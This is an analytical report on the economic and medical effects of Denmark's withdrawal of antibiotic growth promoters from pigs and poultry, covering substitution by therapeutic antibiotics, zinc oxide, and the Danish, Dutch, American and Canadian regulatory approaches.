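The withdrawal did not visibly harm finishers, the older pigs that farmers fatten for slaughter. Their daily weight gain rose by 6%, in line with the earlier trend, and they needed the same amount of feed per kilogram of growth as before. Their death rate went from 3.1% to 3.5%, but it had been rising slowly since at least 1992.

Weaners, pigs just separated from their mothers, did worse after farmers phased out growth promoters for them by the end of 1999. Their death rate rose from an average of 2.9% in 1995–1998 to 3.5% in 1999–2001. Their daily weight gain fell from 422 grams to 411, then partly recovered to 415 by 2001. On 150 farms that researchers followed, farmers treated weaners for diarrhoea about 0.4 times per pig per month in the six months before the withdrawal and about 1.0 times in the six months after.

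Weaning is hard on piglets because, within a few days, they lose their mother's milk and the antibodies in it, switch to solid feed and meet pigs from other litters. Diarrhoea caused by the gut bacteria *E. coli* and *Lawsonia* is common at this age, and the growth promoters had been suppressing it. In 1999, 78% by weight of the growth promoters that Danish farmers still used were olaquindox and carbadox, the only ones with much effect on *E. coli*. Farmers bought these drugs to make piglets grow faster, but the drugs also prevented disease, and the panel noted that a legal definition does not always change a drug's biological effects. Finishers have sturdier guts, so the drugs had little disease to prevent and farmers lost little by giving them up.

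Some of this harm would have happened without Denmark's own policy. In September 1999 the EU banned olaquindox and carbadox, the piglets' main protection against diarrhoea, because they might be toxic to the people handling them. The industry's voluntary withdrawal brought some of the harm forward and added to it, but the size of this effect is unknown.

*Effect of discontinued use of antimicrobial growth promoters*, a study of 68 Danish farms that raised pigs from birth to slaughter, found that the odds of antibiotic treatment for diarrhoea rose by a factor of 2.5 on one measure and 1.6 on another in the first year after withdrawal. Some farms had serious problems and others almost none, so a small average loss could still mean a large loss for an unlucky or badly run farm.

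### 80% of the benefit for 20% of the cost?

Hayes and Jensen concluded in *Choices* that Denmark got "80 percent of the benefits for 20 percent of the costs" by withdrawing growth promoters from finishing pigs first, and the reverse when it moved on to weaned piglets. They gave no calculation, but their figures allow a rough check.

One measure of the benefit is the weight of growth promoters that farmers stopped using. Danish farmers gave pigs 107 tonnes in 1997 and 49 tonnes in 1998, the year they stopped using them in finishers. By 1999 use had fallen to 12 tonnes, but part of the later fall came from EU bans and from farmers who were already phasing out the drugs for weaners. The first step, withdrawal from finishers, therefore accounts for between 54% and 89% of the reduction, and 80% is plausible. If the benefit is instead measured as the fall in all antibiotics given to pigs, including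 medicines, the first step accounts for an even larger share, because total use rose again after the second step, withdrawal from weaners.

Finishing's share of the cost depends on which losses one counts. In the American forecast, slower fattening accounts for $1.05 of the $4.50, or 23%. Adding the penalty for light pigs, which the economists also linked to finishing, raises this to 38%. The Danish authorities had set a tax of about $2 a head on finishers given growth promoters, based on their farm experts' estimate of what the drugs were worth at that stage. That would be around half of the total cost, though Hayes and colleagues thought the $2 too high. The WHO panel detected no loss among finishers.

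So the "20 percent" could be anything from nearly zero to about half. The general point still holds, because on almost any estimate the first step cost much less per tonne of drugs avoided. It probably also did more for human medicine, since doctors do not use olaquindox or carbadox, the main drugs that weaners lost.

### The dispute over piglet deaths

Piglet deaths became the main evidence cited by people who opposed the bans. *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* (Hao, Cheng and colleagues, 2014) reports that after the ban in Denmark, deaths among weaned piglets rose from 2.7% to 3.5% and intestinal disease rose by 600%. It also reports that deaths rose by 1.5% in Sweden, which in the original data means 1.5 percentage points.

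Schlundt and Aarestrup (2017), in a commentary on *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*, called the review "full of flaws and misinterpretations". They could not find the 600% figure in either of the two works cited for it. They accepted that more piglets died after the ban than just before it, but objected that Hao and colleagues had compared only the years on either side. They wrote that deaths were already rising before the ban, so the ban was probably not the cause, and that the death rate had begun to fall by 2002 and kept falling. They also thought that the review reflected the perspective of the drug industry. Aarestrup has a stake in the argument too, because he was defending his own earlier analysis of the Danish records.

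By the panel's figures, diarrhoea treatments rose from 0.4 to 1.0 per pig per month, an increase of 150%, not 600%. Even this probably overstates the rise in illness, because farmers treated pigs on their own judgement and vets rarely confirmed the diagnosis. The 68-farm study points to an increase of a similar size. Without a source, there is no reason to believe the 600% figure.

The effect on deaths is harder to judge. The panel's figures, 2.9% before the withdrawal and 3.5% after, are close to those of Hao and colleagues, and the panel noted that the increase lasted at least two years. But it counted 1999 as a year "after" the withdrawal even though many farmers were still using growth promoters in weaners. In 2000 vets also diagnosed the first Danish cases of a new viral wasting disease that weakens young pigs' immune systems. The long-run record supports Schlundt and Aarestrup. Death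 rates among weaners and finishers were about the same in 2008 as in 1992, both groups were growing faster, and the average sow produced 25 pigs for slaughter in 2007, up from 21 in 1992. This is good evidence that the withdrawal did no lasting damage, although better breeding and housing could have hidden a small loss.

Campaigners on both sides overstated the evidence. The National Pork Board cited press reports that the number of Danish pigs dying of illness had risen by 25% between 1995 and 2005. That figure was not adjusted for the growth in Danish pig production, from 19 million pigs raised for slaughter in 1993 to 22 million in 2004. On the other side, Pew's *Denmark's Ban on Growth Promoting Antibiotics in Food Animals* (2010), a fact sheet from an American charity that supported restrictions, said that diarrhoea treatments in young pigs were back to normal within a year. The WHO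 panel had found this in finishers, but in weaners treatments stayed high for a year with no sign of decline.

### Evidence from American farms

Graham and colleagues (2007) analysed trials by Perdue, a large American chicken producer, and found that growth promoters lost farmers money. *Natural solution to antibiotic resistance*, a review of viruses that kill bacteria, reports that the treated birds sold for slightly more, but not enough to cover the more expensive feed. The loss was just under one cent a chicken, or about 0.45% of the total cost. That is small, but across a large company's flocks it is a reason to stop. Controlled studies in Canada also found no significant overall gain from a range of feed drugs, according to *Antibiotics in Canadian poultry productions and anticipated alternatives*, although penicillin and one other drug did help the birds use feed more efficiently.

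In the broadest American study, *Economics of Antibiotic Use in U.S. Livestock Production*, US Department of Agriculture economists Sneeringer, MacDonald and colleagues (2015) used national farm surveys and found that farms using antibiotics for purposes other than treating disease were 1% to 3% more productive, a difference that was not statistically significant. They estimated that if a restriction did raise costs by 1% to 3%, wholesale prices would rise by about 1% and output would fall by less than 1%. Farms that had relied on the drugs would produce 1% to 2% less, but higher prices would limit the fall in the value of their sales to less than 1%. Farms that had never used the drugs would gain from the higher prices without any new costs.

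*The Banning of Anti-Microbial Growth Promoters and Farm Efficiency Effects* (Lawson, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier estimate with the same pattern. It found that under a ban, American pig farmers who used the drugs would lose $45.5 million and those who did not would gain $52.5 million. By that estimate, a ban would mostly move money from one group of farmers to another, and shoppers would pay a little more. This may help explain why not all farmers opposed restrictions.

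American farmers were also giving up growth promoters before the government asked them to. In 2000, 82% of farms with weaned piglets put antibiotics in the feed to speed growth, and by 2006 only 24.5% did, according to surveys compiled by the USDA Economic Research Service. Farmers would hardly have dropped the drugs so fast if the drugs had been worth much. A later decline is less certain. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of finishing pigs from farms that reported using growth promoters fell from 52% to 40%, but the share from farms that did not know or did not answer rose from 7% to 22%. Many pig farmers work under contract to a large company that mixes the feed, and they may not know what is in it.

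### Why the drugs became less valuable

Growth promoters seem to work largely by suppressing infections that are too mild for a farmer to notice but still divert an animal's energy from growth. These infections are more common in dirty, crowded barns than in clean ones. The National Research Council cited research from as early as 1953 indicating that antibiotics in feed do most for animals under stress from poor food and sanitation. It inferred that well-run farms would lose little from a ban, and that a ban might even make the industry more efficient in the long run by rewarding better care, although some farmers would go out of business.

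Industry representatives told Pew that more frequent cleaning, better ventilation, later weaning, extra space and changes in feed had replaced routine antibiotics on most Danish farms. In the United States, about a fifth of pig production in 2003 still came from farms without all-in, all-out housing, and Hayes and colleagues expected some of those farmers to quit if a ban forced them to invest. Breeding probably also reduced the value of the drugs, because drugs have less to improve in an animal that already turns feed into meat efficiently.

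Trials on research farms can give a misleading picture of commercial ones. In five controlled Danish experiments, growth promoters made weaners grow 10.8% faster on average. When the whole country stopped using them, growth fell by only 2.6%. This surprised the WHO panel, which would have expected research pigs to be healthier and to benefit less. The drugs may never have done much on ordinary farms. Alternatively, farmers may have made up for the loss with cleaner housing, different feed and more medicine. In that case, the 2.6% understates the drugs' effect, and some of the cost of withdrawing them was in buildings and wages.

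### Why before-and-after figures cannot settle it

When a country bans a drug, no farms there still use it, so researchers can only compare the same farms before and after the ban. The effects of anything else that changed in between get mixed up with those of the ban. In Denmark, this included a campaign against *Salmonella*, new animal welfare rules, the viral wasting disease and a swing in pork prices. In Sweden, economists estimated that farm reforms had added about $7.67 to the cost of a pig, but they attributed half of that to welfare laws that took effect at the same time as the ban. Attributing the whole increase to the ban would have doubled its estimated cost.

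Surveys that compare users with non-users in a single year avoid this problem, but badly run farms may be more likely to use growth promoters, which would make the drugs look useless even if they help. Controlled experiments avoid both problems, but farmers in an experiment cannot respond as they would in real life, by cleaning the barn or changing the feed.

Lawson and colleagues tried to get around this problem by following the same Danish farms for 13 years and measuring total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, such as feed, labour and animals. This measure should reflect at least some of the adjustments that the WHO panel could not price. They found no significant effect from the bans. But they had complete data for only 11 farms, which kept more sows than average, and an effect of 1% would be very hard to detect with so few farms. One of the 11 became much less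 efficient after the ban, and the researchers thought that farms like it might have to close.

Denmark staggered its withdrawal of growth promoters by the age of the pig, so nearly every farm changed at the same time, which left no group for comparison. The effect on farmers could have been clearer if some farms had stopped earlier than others.

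## Did farmers replace the banned antibiotics with others?

Danish pig farmers kept their losses small partly by buying more medicine. A ban on growth promoters does less good if vets then prescribe other antibiotics for the same animals. This is a form of substitution, in which a restricted product is replaced by another that serves the same purpose and may carry the same risk. Medicines offset about 44% of the growth promoters that Danish farmers gave up between 1996 and 2002 when measured by weight, but at most about 5% when measured in days on antibiotics.

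### One growth promoter for another

Farmers were switching drugs before they gave up growth promoters altogether. In 1994, the year before the government banned avoparcin, they used 24.1 tonnes of the drug, which is related to vancomycin. Between 1994 and 1996 they raised their use of another growth promoter, tylosin, from 37.1 to 68.4 tonnes, and the total weight of growth promoters fell by only 9%, according to WHO figures. Bacteria that resist tylosin can also resist erythromycin, a related drug that doctors prescribe, so the ban on avoparcin may have moved some of the risk from one human medicine to another. The ban was probably still worthwhile, because vancomycin matters much more than erythromycin for treating the infections in question.

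These figures don't prove that tylosin replaced avoparcin, because tylosin use had also changed when there was no ban to explain it, falling from 42.6 tonnes in 1990 to 27.0 in 1992. But a farmer who loses one drug and can still buy many others has little reason to change how he keeps his pigs.

### From feed to prescription

Once farmers had stopped using all antibiotic growth promoters, they could get antibiotics only through a vet. The table shows how many tonnes of antibiotics Danish food animals received each year as growth promoters and as medicines.

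| Year | Growth promoters | Medicines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 115.8 | 89.9 | 205.7 |
| 1996 | 105.5 | 48.0 | 153.5 |
| 1998 | 49.3 | 57.3 | 106.6 |
| 1999 | 12.3 | 61.9 | 74.2 |
| 2000 | about 0 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| 2001 | about 0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| 2002 | about 0 | 94.3 | 94.3 |

The answer depends heavily on the starting year. Total antibiotic use fell by 54% between 1994 and 2001, the figure in the WHO panel's summary, and by 39% between 1996 and 2002. But it rose by 26% between 1999 and 2001, which may explain why critics said the full ban had increased use.

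Comparisons that start in 1994 make the ban look more effective than it was. Medicine use almost halved between 1994 and 1996, when avoparcin was the only growth promoter that farmers had lost. Most of that fall was in tetracyclines, which went from 36.5 to 12.9 tonnes. The most likely cause is a separate policy, the 1995 cap on what vets could earn from selling antibiotics. The source of the figures also changed at about that time, and the panel warned that the older ones might be incomplete. If so, the real fall between 1994 and 1996 was even larger, but the ban still deserves little credit for it. CIDRAP's *WHO calls for an end to antibiotic use in healthy animals* (2017) reports that WHO officials still started from 1994 when they told reporters that Danish use had fallen by 49% while meat production had grown by 15%.

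Starting in 1999 biases the comparison in the other direction, because farmers had already given up nearly 90% of the growth promoters they were using in 1996. The comparison is then between the last 12 tonnes of growth promoters and all the extra medicine of the next few years, including whatever vets prescribed against the new wasting disease of 2000.

The fairest starting point is 1996, after the cap on vets' earnings and before the general withdrawal. Medicine use that year was close to its 1990 level of 53.4 tonnes, so it does not look unusual. Compared with 1996, farmers gave up 105.5 tonnes of growth promoters and bought 46.3 more tonnes of medicine, which is 44% of the amount they gave up. Growth in pig production explains only some of the extra medicine, because Danish farmers also used more per kilogram of slaughtered animal, about 24 milligrams in 1997 and about 40 in 2001.

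The American Veterinary Medical Association made the narrower complaint that after the ban "animal deaths and disease rose, requiring more therapeutic antibiotic use", as Western Livestock Journal's *WHO suggests antibiotic ban in livestock* reports. Therapeutic use did rise, but the complaint leaves out the much larger quantity of growth promoters that farmers stopped using.

### Why tonnes mislead

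Drugs differ in strength, so a tonne of one can treat far more animals than a tonne of another. A pig needs 4 milligrams of tylosin a day for each kilogram it weighs, but 25 milligrams of chlortetracycline. A kilogram of tylosin can therefore treat 5,000 pigs weighing 50 kilograms for a day, while a kilogram of chlortetracycline can treat only 800. If farmers replaced a tonne of tylosin with a tonne of chlortetracycline, sales by weight would not change, but days of treatment would fall by 84%.

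WHO's panel avoided this problem by converting some of the figures into daily doses, dividing the weight of the drug by what a standard pig needs for a day's treatment. The tylosin that farmers fed for growth in 1996 came to about 350 million daily doses. In 2000 they used about 50 million doses to treat disease, a seventh as much. Exposure fell by more than this, because the dose for growth was about half the dose for treatment, so the 1996 supply would have lasted for nearly 700 million pig-days.

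Nobody had recorded how many animals ate growth promoters, so the panel estimated it from the amounts of drugs and feed used. In 1997 farmers used 107 tonnes of the drugs and about 4.8 million tonnes of feed for chickens and weaned pigs, which gives 22 milligrams of drug per kilogram of feed. The maximum for tylosin, the main drug for older pigs, was 20 milligrams per kilogram. Most of the feed must therefore have contained a growth promoter at close to full strength. On that reasoning, a typical pig ate the drugs for most of the 145 days between weaning and slaughter, and a typical chicken for most of its 42-day life. In 2001 the average pig received 7.9 days of treatment after weaning, and the average chicken less than half a day.

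Days on antibiotics are also an imperfect measure, since a day on a low dose may favour resistant bacteria more or less than a day on a full dose. But the gap is so wide that no plausible adjustment would close it for pigs as a whole.

Only weaners had a large and lasting increase in treatment. On about 120 farms that researchers followed from 1998 to 2000, treatment of weaners rose from roughly 0.8 daily doses per pig per month to 1.5 after the withdrawal, and was still at that level a year later. Treatment of finishers on the same farms doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 doses, then returned to 0.2 within the year. Vets had nominated the farms from among their own clients, so the farms may not have been typical. The national figures for 2001 work out at about 3.4 doses per weaner per month, more than twice the level on these farms, though doses may have been counted differently in the two sources.

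### Which drugs came back

Three groups of medicines account for three-quarters of the increase between 1996 and 2002. Macrolides (the class that includes tylosin) and some related drugs rose from 7.6 to 21.2 tonnes, tetracyclines from 12.9 to 24.3, and the older, narrower-spectrum penicillins from 7.2 to 16.9. Doctors also prescribe drugs from all three groups to people.

This gave opponents of the ban a better argument than the one about tonnes. AVMA's *WHO weighs in on antimicrobial debate again* reports that in 2003 the Coalition for Animal Health, an American industry group, cited a review which concluded that Europe's bans had increased the use in animals of drugs that matter in human medicine. In Denmark, use of tetracyclines and penicillins did increase. But total use of macrolides and related drugs, for growth promotion and treatment combined, fell from 76 tonnes in 1996 to 21 in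 2002, because the macrolide tylosin had been the most popular growth promoter.

The argument is strongest for weaners. The drugs they lost in 1999 were mostly olaquindox and carbadox, which doctors do not use, and they received tetracyclines, macrolides and neomycin instead. But farmers did not turn to the drugs that doctors most want to protect. They used very few cephalosporins before or after the withdrawal. Their use of fluoroquinolones fell sharply between 1998 and 1999, largely because a drug company stopped selling a feed product for pigs over worries about resistance and the authorities asked vets to limit their use.

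Chicken farmers had a safer substitute, the ionophores they were already feeding their birds. Ionophore use in poultry rose from 12.6 tonnes in 1996 to 24.2 in 1999, the year after chicken farmers stopped using growth promoters, and was back to 14.0 by 2002. The national totals in the table exclude ionophores for poultry. Including them would change the fall between 1996 and 2002 from 39% to 35%.

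People don't take ionophores, so resistance to them should do little harm in hospitals, unless it comes with resistance to a drug that people do take (co-selection). American chicken farmers also rely on ionophores. In The Poultry Site's *USDA, industry groups take issue with WHO's latest statement* (2017), a representative of American poultry vets said that most antibiotics used in poultry were ionophores. Total antibiotic use in poultry is therefore hard to interpret without a breakdown by drug.

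### The Netherlands and Norway

Farmers did not always replace the banned antibiotics with others. *Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production* (Dewulf, Joosten and colleagues, 2022) reports that vets prescribed more antibiotics after the bans in Denmark and the Netherlands but not in Norway. It calls the increase temporary, which understates it. In the Netherlands, prescriptions for treatment offset the reduction from the ban until the government intervened again. Maron and colleagues record that sales of antibiotics for treatment were still 495 tonnes in 2009, three years after the last growth promoters became illegal, and fell to 338 tonnes by 2011, after the government set a national target. In Denmark, vets prescribed about 87 tonnes in 2024, including for pets, compared with 48 tonnes for food animals in 1996, although Denmark now raises more pigs.

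A prescription also doesn't prove that an animal was ill. Dewulf and colleagues describe a survey of 180 pig farms in nine European countries, where the average course of antibiotics in feed or water lasted 10.6 days and one in ten lasted at least three weeks. The most common reason farms gave for treatment was "general" (37.5%). But nearly 12% of the farms gave no group treatments, so at least some farms can raise pigs without routine drugs.

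### Zinc oxide

To prevent diarrhoea in newly weaned piglets, farmers fed them large doses of zinc oxide, which is not an antibiotic. They had once used olaquindox and carbadox in the same way. When researchers asked 116 European pig experts to rank the alternatives to antibiotics, zinc came third, behind better hygiene and disease control on the farm and better vaccination.

Zinc has an external cost too, because it ends up on fields and can wash into rivers and lakes. The EU withdrew zinc oxide as a medicine from June 2022, and Danish vets went back to antibiotics. *EU ban on medicinal zinc for animals* (2023), from the DTU National Food Institute, a Danish university institute that helps run the country's monitoring, reports that piglets received neomycin instead. The weight of antibiotics used still fell by 1.4% that year, but farmers treated pigs about as often as before, so weight alone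 would have hidden the change. EMA, the EU's medicines agency, notes that bacteria quickly became resistant to neomycin, which led vets to use other drugs as well.

It is hard to say how much of the later increase was due to the loss of zinc. *The Effect of the Discontinued Use of Zinc Oxide on Antimicrobial Usage* (Nielsen, Aarestrup and colleagues, 2025) analysed prescriptions for Danish pig farms from 2018 to 2023. Weaners received about 5% more antibiotics in the first five months after the withdrawal and about 17% more after that. But use also rose on farms that had not used zinc in the year before, by about 19% from a lower starting point. Something besides the loss of zinc must have raised use on those farms, and it may have raised use on the others too.

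An EU regulation that took effect in January 2022, five months before zinc was withdrawn, may explain the increase in antibiotic use. It required vets to follow the dose and duration on the label. Kruse (2025), in a presentation on Danish antibiotic use, points out that Danish vets had often prescribed lower doses for shorter periods, so use could have gone up without any more pigs falling ill. Danish farms also produced more piglets, which DTU National Food Institute (2024) thought explained much of the increase. More piglets could raise the total kilograms of antibiotics used, but would not explain the extra doses per pig that Nielsen and colleagues found.

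In *Reduced levels of zinc for weaners*, a presentation for the Danish farm industry, the farming lobbyists Dahl and Maribo (2026) showed that antibiotic doses per weaner rose from 5.46 in 2021 to 6.39 in 2023. They recommended allowing more zinc in feed, though less than the old medicinal doses, and assumed that antibiotic use would then return to its 2021 level. They reasonably argue that newly weaned pigs eat too little to get the zinc they need. In the trial they cite, pigs whose zinc levels had dropped had diarrhoea on about one and a half times as many days as other pigs. But their forecast attributes the whole increase in antibiotic use to the reduction in zinc, and evidence from farms that had never relied on zinc suggests that this overstates its effect.

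Results since then have been mixed. In 2024 the use of neomycin and its relatives in weaners fell by 4.1%, which Duarte, Pessoa and colleagues (2025) took as a sign that farmers were adjusting, in the national monitoring report *Summary DANMAP 2024*. On an average day that year, 11.6% of Danish weaners were on antibiotics, close to the 11.3% that WHO's panel had estimated for 2001. Officials have since revised the doses used in this calculation, so the comparison is rough, but weaners do not seem to need far fewer drugs than they did just after the ban. The weight of antibiotics given to all pigs rose by another 2% in 2025, to 74.9 tonnes, according to *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (2026), a press release from the Danish animal welfare charity Dyrenes Beskyttelse. It then fell in the first half of 2026, after the authorities tightened their limits on heavy users, according to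 Bønløkke's *Tegn på markant fald i antibiotikaforbruget hos grise* (2026).

British pig farms also lost zinc oxide in 2022. They used 72 milligrams of antibiotic per kilogram of livestock that year, 85 in 2023 and 86 in 2024, according to the trade publication eFeedLink (2025). The figure fell to 77 in 2025, according to *UK* (2026), from the British farm levy board AHDB. PigUA.info's *UK pig sector cuts antibiotic use by 72% over the past decade* calls this a slight short-term rise. An increase of 18% in one year is not all that slight, but most of the rise had been reversed by 2025.

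### A measure of substitution

A ban works to the extent that the harm it removes does not come back in another form. One can write this as a fraction:

substitution = (extra use of replacements × harm per unit) ÷ (banned use that stopped × harm per unit)

If the result is 0, nothing came back. If it is 1, the ban achieved nothing, and above 1 it made matters worse.

If a tonne used for treatment does as much harm as a tonne of growth promoter, the increase in treatment in Denmark from 1996 to 2002 offset 0.44 of the benefit of removing growth promoters (46.3 ÷ 105.5 tonnes). This ratio depends heavily on the starting year: it is 0.04 from 1994 and 2.6 from 1999. Measured in days, the typical pig gave up about 145 days on growth promoters and received 7.9 days of treatment, so the ratio would be only 0.05 even if all that treatment had been new. In that case, a day of treatment would have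 to do about 18 times as much harm as a day on a growth promoter to cancel the ban's benefit.

Denmark already weights antibiotics by harm. Since 2016, its penalty scheme for heavy-use farms has counted fluoroquinolones, cephalosporins and colistin at ten times their actual use and tetracyclines at one and a half times, as Duarte and colleagues explain. Officials chose these weights to change what vets prescribe, so they are judgements rather than measurements of harm, but they allow a useful test. Even if every day of treatment in 2001 had involved a drug from the tenfold group, substitution would have been only about 0.54.

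The result is much less favourable for weaners. On the study farms they received about 0.7 extra doses a month and gave up at most 30 days of growth promoters. The ban would therefore have backfired for them if a day of treatment did more than about 43 times as much harm as a day on olaquindox. That ratio is large, but olaquindox may do almost no harm to human medicine, in which case almost any extra tetracycline could be enough to make the ban backfire. However, counting only resistance leaves out the benefit to farm workers of removing a possibly toxic drug. Replacing an antibiotic with zinc is similarly hard to assess, because it trades resistance for water pollution and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

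The numerator should also include only the extra use that the ban caused. As with farmers' losses, that is hard to isolate without a comparison group. The early records are also limited. Denmark started recording which animals received which drugs only in 2001, more than a year after farmers had stopped adding growth promoters to feed.

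## Did farmers comply, and did the reductions last?

A farmer can obey a ban on growth promoters and still use as many antibiotics as before, by getting the same drugs for medical use. A country can also cut its total use and then lose the reduction over the next few years. Denmark and the Netherlands cut total use and have kept most of the reduction. The United States ended growth promotion with medically important drugs on schedule, and sales fell sharply, but by 2024 they had recovered more than a third of the drop.

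Compliance is easier to check when a rule bans a product than when it bans a purpose. Danish growth promoters were feed additives, so officials could see sales drop to about zero in 2000. The American reform banned only a purpose. When a farmer feeds tetracycline to healthy pigs, nobody else can tell whether the drug is meant to prevent pneumonia or to fatten them.

### How Denmark traced antibiotics to the farm

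Until 1995 Danish vets sold the antibiotics they prescribed, and many earned as much as a third of their income this way (Levy 2014, *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock*). Medicinal use of antibiotics in pigs rose by 33% between 1986 and 1994, according to *Tackling Antimicrobial Use and Resistance in Pig Production* (2019), a history published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization with the Danish food ministry. A government report concluded that most of the increase was overuse, because neither disease nor higher production could explain it.

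From 1995 Danish vets could supply only enough medicine to start a treatment, at a fixed price with no mark-up, and farmers had to buy the rest from a pharmacy. This reform is the most likely reason that medicine use almost halved between 1994 and 1996. Vets, who used to earn more when pigs fell ill, made up the lost income by charging for advice. Under contracts introduced at the same time, a vet visits the farm 12 times a year for a fee that doesn't depend on whether the pigs are ill, and the farmer may keep medicines to treat animals between visits. These contracts became compulsory for large pig farms in 2010 and now cover more than 95% of the country's pigs.

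Danish law also requires a prescription for every antibiotic and forbids preventive use, but a vet may treat a whole group of animals once an infection has appeared among them.

VetStat, a register that the government launched in August 2000, records sales of prescription medicines for farm animals by farm, species, age group and reason for treatment. Pharmacies enter most of the data on pigs when they make the sale. Another register holds the number of animals on each farm, so officials can work out how heavily each farm uses antibiotics. For example, if a drug's daily dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a 10-kilogram piglet needs 50 milligrams a day. A farm with 2,000 piglets that buys 300 grams in a month has bought 6,000 daily doses for 60,000 piglet-days, so it is treating about 10% of its piglets on an average day.

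The register did not reduce antibiotic use by itself. Total use rose in line with pig production between 2001 and 2009. Officials used the data mainly to compare vets with one another and to talk to those whose prescribing looked unusual. Levy reports that use per kilogram of pig fell by more than half between 1992 and 2008, but most of that fall came from ending the use of growth promoters and from the 1995 reform, before VetStat had collected much data.

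Antibiotic use fell again after the Danish government began using its data to penalise farms with high use. In 2010 it set a target of cutting use in farm animals by 10% from the 2009 level by 2013, and introduced the "yellow card" scheme. A farm that exceeds a fixed threshold gets a yellow card and has nine months to bring its use back below it. If it fails, it gets a red card and must keep fewer animals. Denmark met the 10% target, and FAO put the reduction in the pig sector at 25% by 2019.

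No farm had received a red card by then, which could mean that the threat worked or that the thresholds were generous. The scheme very likely had a real effect. Some farms with yellow cards had probably just had a bad year, and their use would have fallen anyway, but that cannot explain a fall in the national total. Farms above the threshold spent more on vaccines, better feed and veterinary advice, but their profits fell by only 1% in the first year. Sales of pig vaccines rose from 28 million doses in 2009 to 55 million in 2017. FAO's account is favourable to the scheme and is described in its foreword as a "retrospective tribute" to the people behind the reforms. The pig industry and the ministry that runs the scheme both contributed to the account.

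Denmark also acted against particular drugs. Since 2002, vets who want to give pigs a fluoroquinolone have had to show with a laboratory test that it is necessary and send the documents to the authorities within two weeks. Use fell from 200 kilograms in 2001 to almost nothing. In 2010 the farmers' own organisation asked them to stop using the newer cephalosporins in pigs, and annual use is now less than a kilogram. Use of colistin, a last-resort drug in hospitals, fell to almost zero after 2016, when officials began counting its use several times over towards the yellow-card threshold. They first planned to count tetracycline at 1.2 times its actual use, but raised this to 1.5 after a public debate about whether 1.2 was enough. Farmers usually changed what they bought before the new thresholds took effect.

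A tax had less effect. In 2013 Denmark raised the tax on critically important veterinary antibiotics to 11%, and its regulator does not think that taxes alone change what farmers buy. The Danish tax is a poor test of the much larger fee that Hollis and Ahmed discussed, but it suggests that a small fee on a cheap drug mostly raises revenue.

Most of the Danish reduction has lasted. Farm animals received about 100 tonnes of antibiotics in 2017, and the 2024 total was about 87 tonnes even with pets included. But use in pigs rose slightly after farmers lost access to zinc oxide in 2022.

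### The Dutch targets

The Netherlands cut antibiotic use more deeply, after a slow start. According to *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use* (Wallinga, Smit and colleagues, 2022), researchers discovered in 2005 that many Dutch pigs carried MRSA, a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics, and that it had spread to farmers, their families and vets. The government set up a taskforce, which led to national action plans, but it set no targets for reducing use. The EU's 2006 ban on growth promoters did not reduce total use either, because vets prescribed more antibiotics.

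The government changed course a few years later, after resistant bacteria were found in retail chicken across the country and a prominent news story linked them to a death. It decided to cut antibiotic use in farm animals to 50% below the 2009 level by 2013 and 70% below by 2015, and prohibited preventive use. In 2010 a new independent body, the Netherlands Veterinary Medicines Authority, began collecting data from every farm. It set benchmarks for how much a farm should use and later for how much a vet should prescribe.

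By 2019 sales were 69.6% below their 2009 level of 495 tonnes, which implies sales of about 150 tonnes. The country had essentially met its 70% target, but four years late.

Dutch vets still sell the drugs they prescribe, so a country can make a large cut in antibiotic use without reforming vets' incomes as Denmark did. Researchers cannot easily tell which Dutch measure mattered most, because the targets, the benchmarks and the ban on preventive use all arrived within a few years. Levy emphasises fines for overuse, while Wallinga and colleagues describe a system in which the government left most of the work to farmers and vets. Wallinga and colleagues conclude only that a ban on growth promoters, or an action plan without compulsory targets, is likely to do little to reduce total use.

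Total antibiotic use can also fall while use of an important drug rises. Dutch farmers almost stopped using fluoroquinolones and the newer cephalosporins, but their use of colistin rose by 62% from 2017. The authority then set a target of ending colistin use in food animals.

### What the American rules left open

The American restrictions took full effect in January 2017, and sales fell sharply that year.

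| Year | Medically important antibiotics sold for US food animals (million kg) | Compared with the 2015 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7.7 | −21% |
| 2015 | 9.7 | 0 |
| 2016 | 8.4 | −13% |
| 2017 | 5.6 | −42% |
| 2020 | 6.0 | −38% |
| 2023 | about 6.1 | −37% |
| 2024 | about 7.1 | −27% |

The starting year matters here as much as it did in Denmark. The reduction still looks substantial in 2024 when measured from 2015, but it is only about 8% when measured from 2009, when the FDA's records begin. That is because sales rose by a quarter over the six years in which the FDA was encouraging farmers to use antibiotics "judiciously".

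In 2009, 72% of the medically important antibiotics sold had labels that allowed use for growth as well as for disease. If farmers had bought most of these drugs only for growth, sales could have fallen much further than they did. Wallinga and colleagues think that many farmers continued the same use but called it prevention, because the doses and durations that labels allow for prevention are often identical or nearly identical to the old ones for growth. The FDA counts prevention as a therapeutic use even when no animal in the herd is ill. *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), a fact sheet from the animal welfare group Farm Forward, notes that more than 100 antibiotic feed products still had no time limit in 2026.

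Farmers responded differently to the federal rule. Between 2016 and 2020, sales of the restricted drugs per kilogram of animal fell by 73% for chickens and by about 30% for cattle and pigs, and hardly changed for turkeys. Chickens live only five or six weeks, which leaves less time for treatment, and their producers could use ionophores instead. Many shoppers also wanted chicken raised without antibiotics, and the drugs had barely covered their cost. The chicken industry would probably have cut its use a good deal even without the rule.

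In 2018 Canada made medically important antibiotics for animals prescription-only and removed growth claims from labels, much as the United States had done. Average sales fell 11%, from 101.7 milligrams per kilogram of animal before the change to 90.1 in 2019–2023. Researchers at Public Health Ontario found that the policy had no statistically significant effect, overall or for any species, province or class of drug, according to CIDRAP's *Policy changes in Canada had little effect on sales of antibiotics*. The policy may still have had some effect, because an 11% fall is hard to distinguish from chance with so few years of data, and the researchers suggest that some farmers may have changed their practices before the rules took full effect. They still think the rules were a necessary basis for further measures.

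The biggest difference between the United States and Denmark is what the government knows about antibiotic use on farms. The FDA publishes national sales every year, but its data on how farms use the drugs come from pilot projects. Feed mills, vets and farmers must keep the vet's orders for medicated feed for two years. Between 2016 and 2018 the FDA inspected these records at 278 feed distributors, 21 farms and 14 veterinary practices or individual vets, but it published no figures on use. No equivalent rule covers antibiotics given in drinking water or by injection. American officials therefore cannot calculate each farm's antibiotic use, as Danish officials do to decide whether to issue a yellow card.

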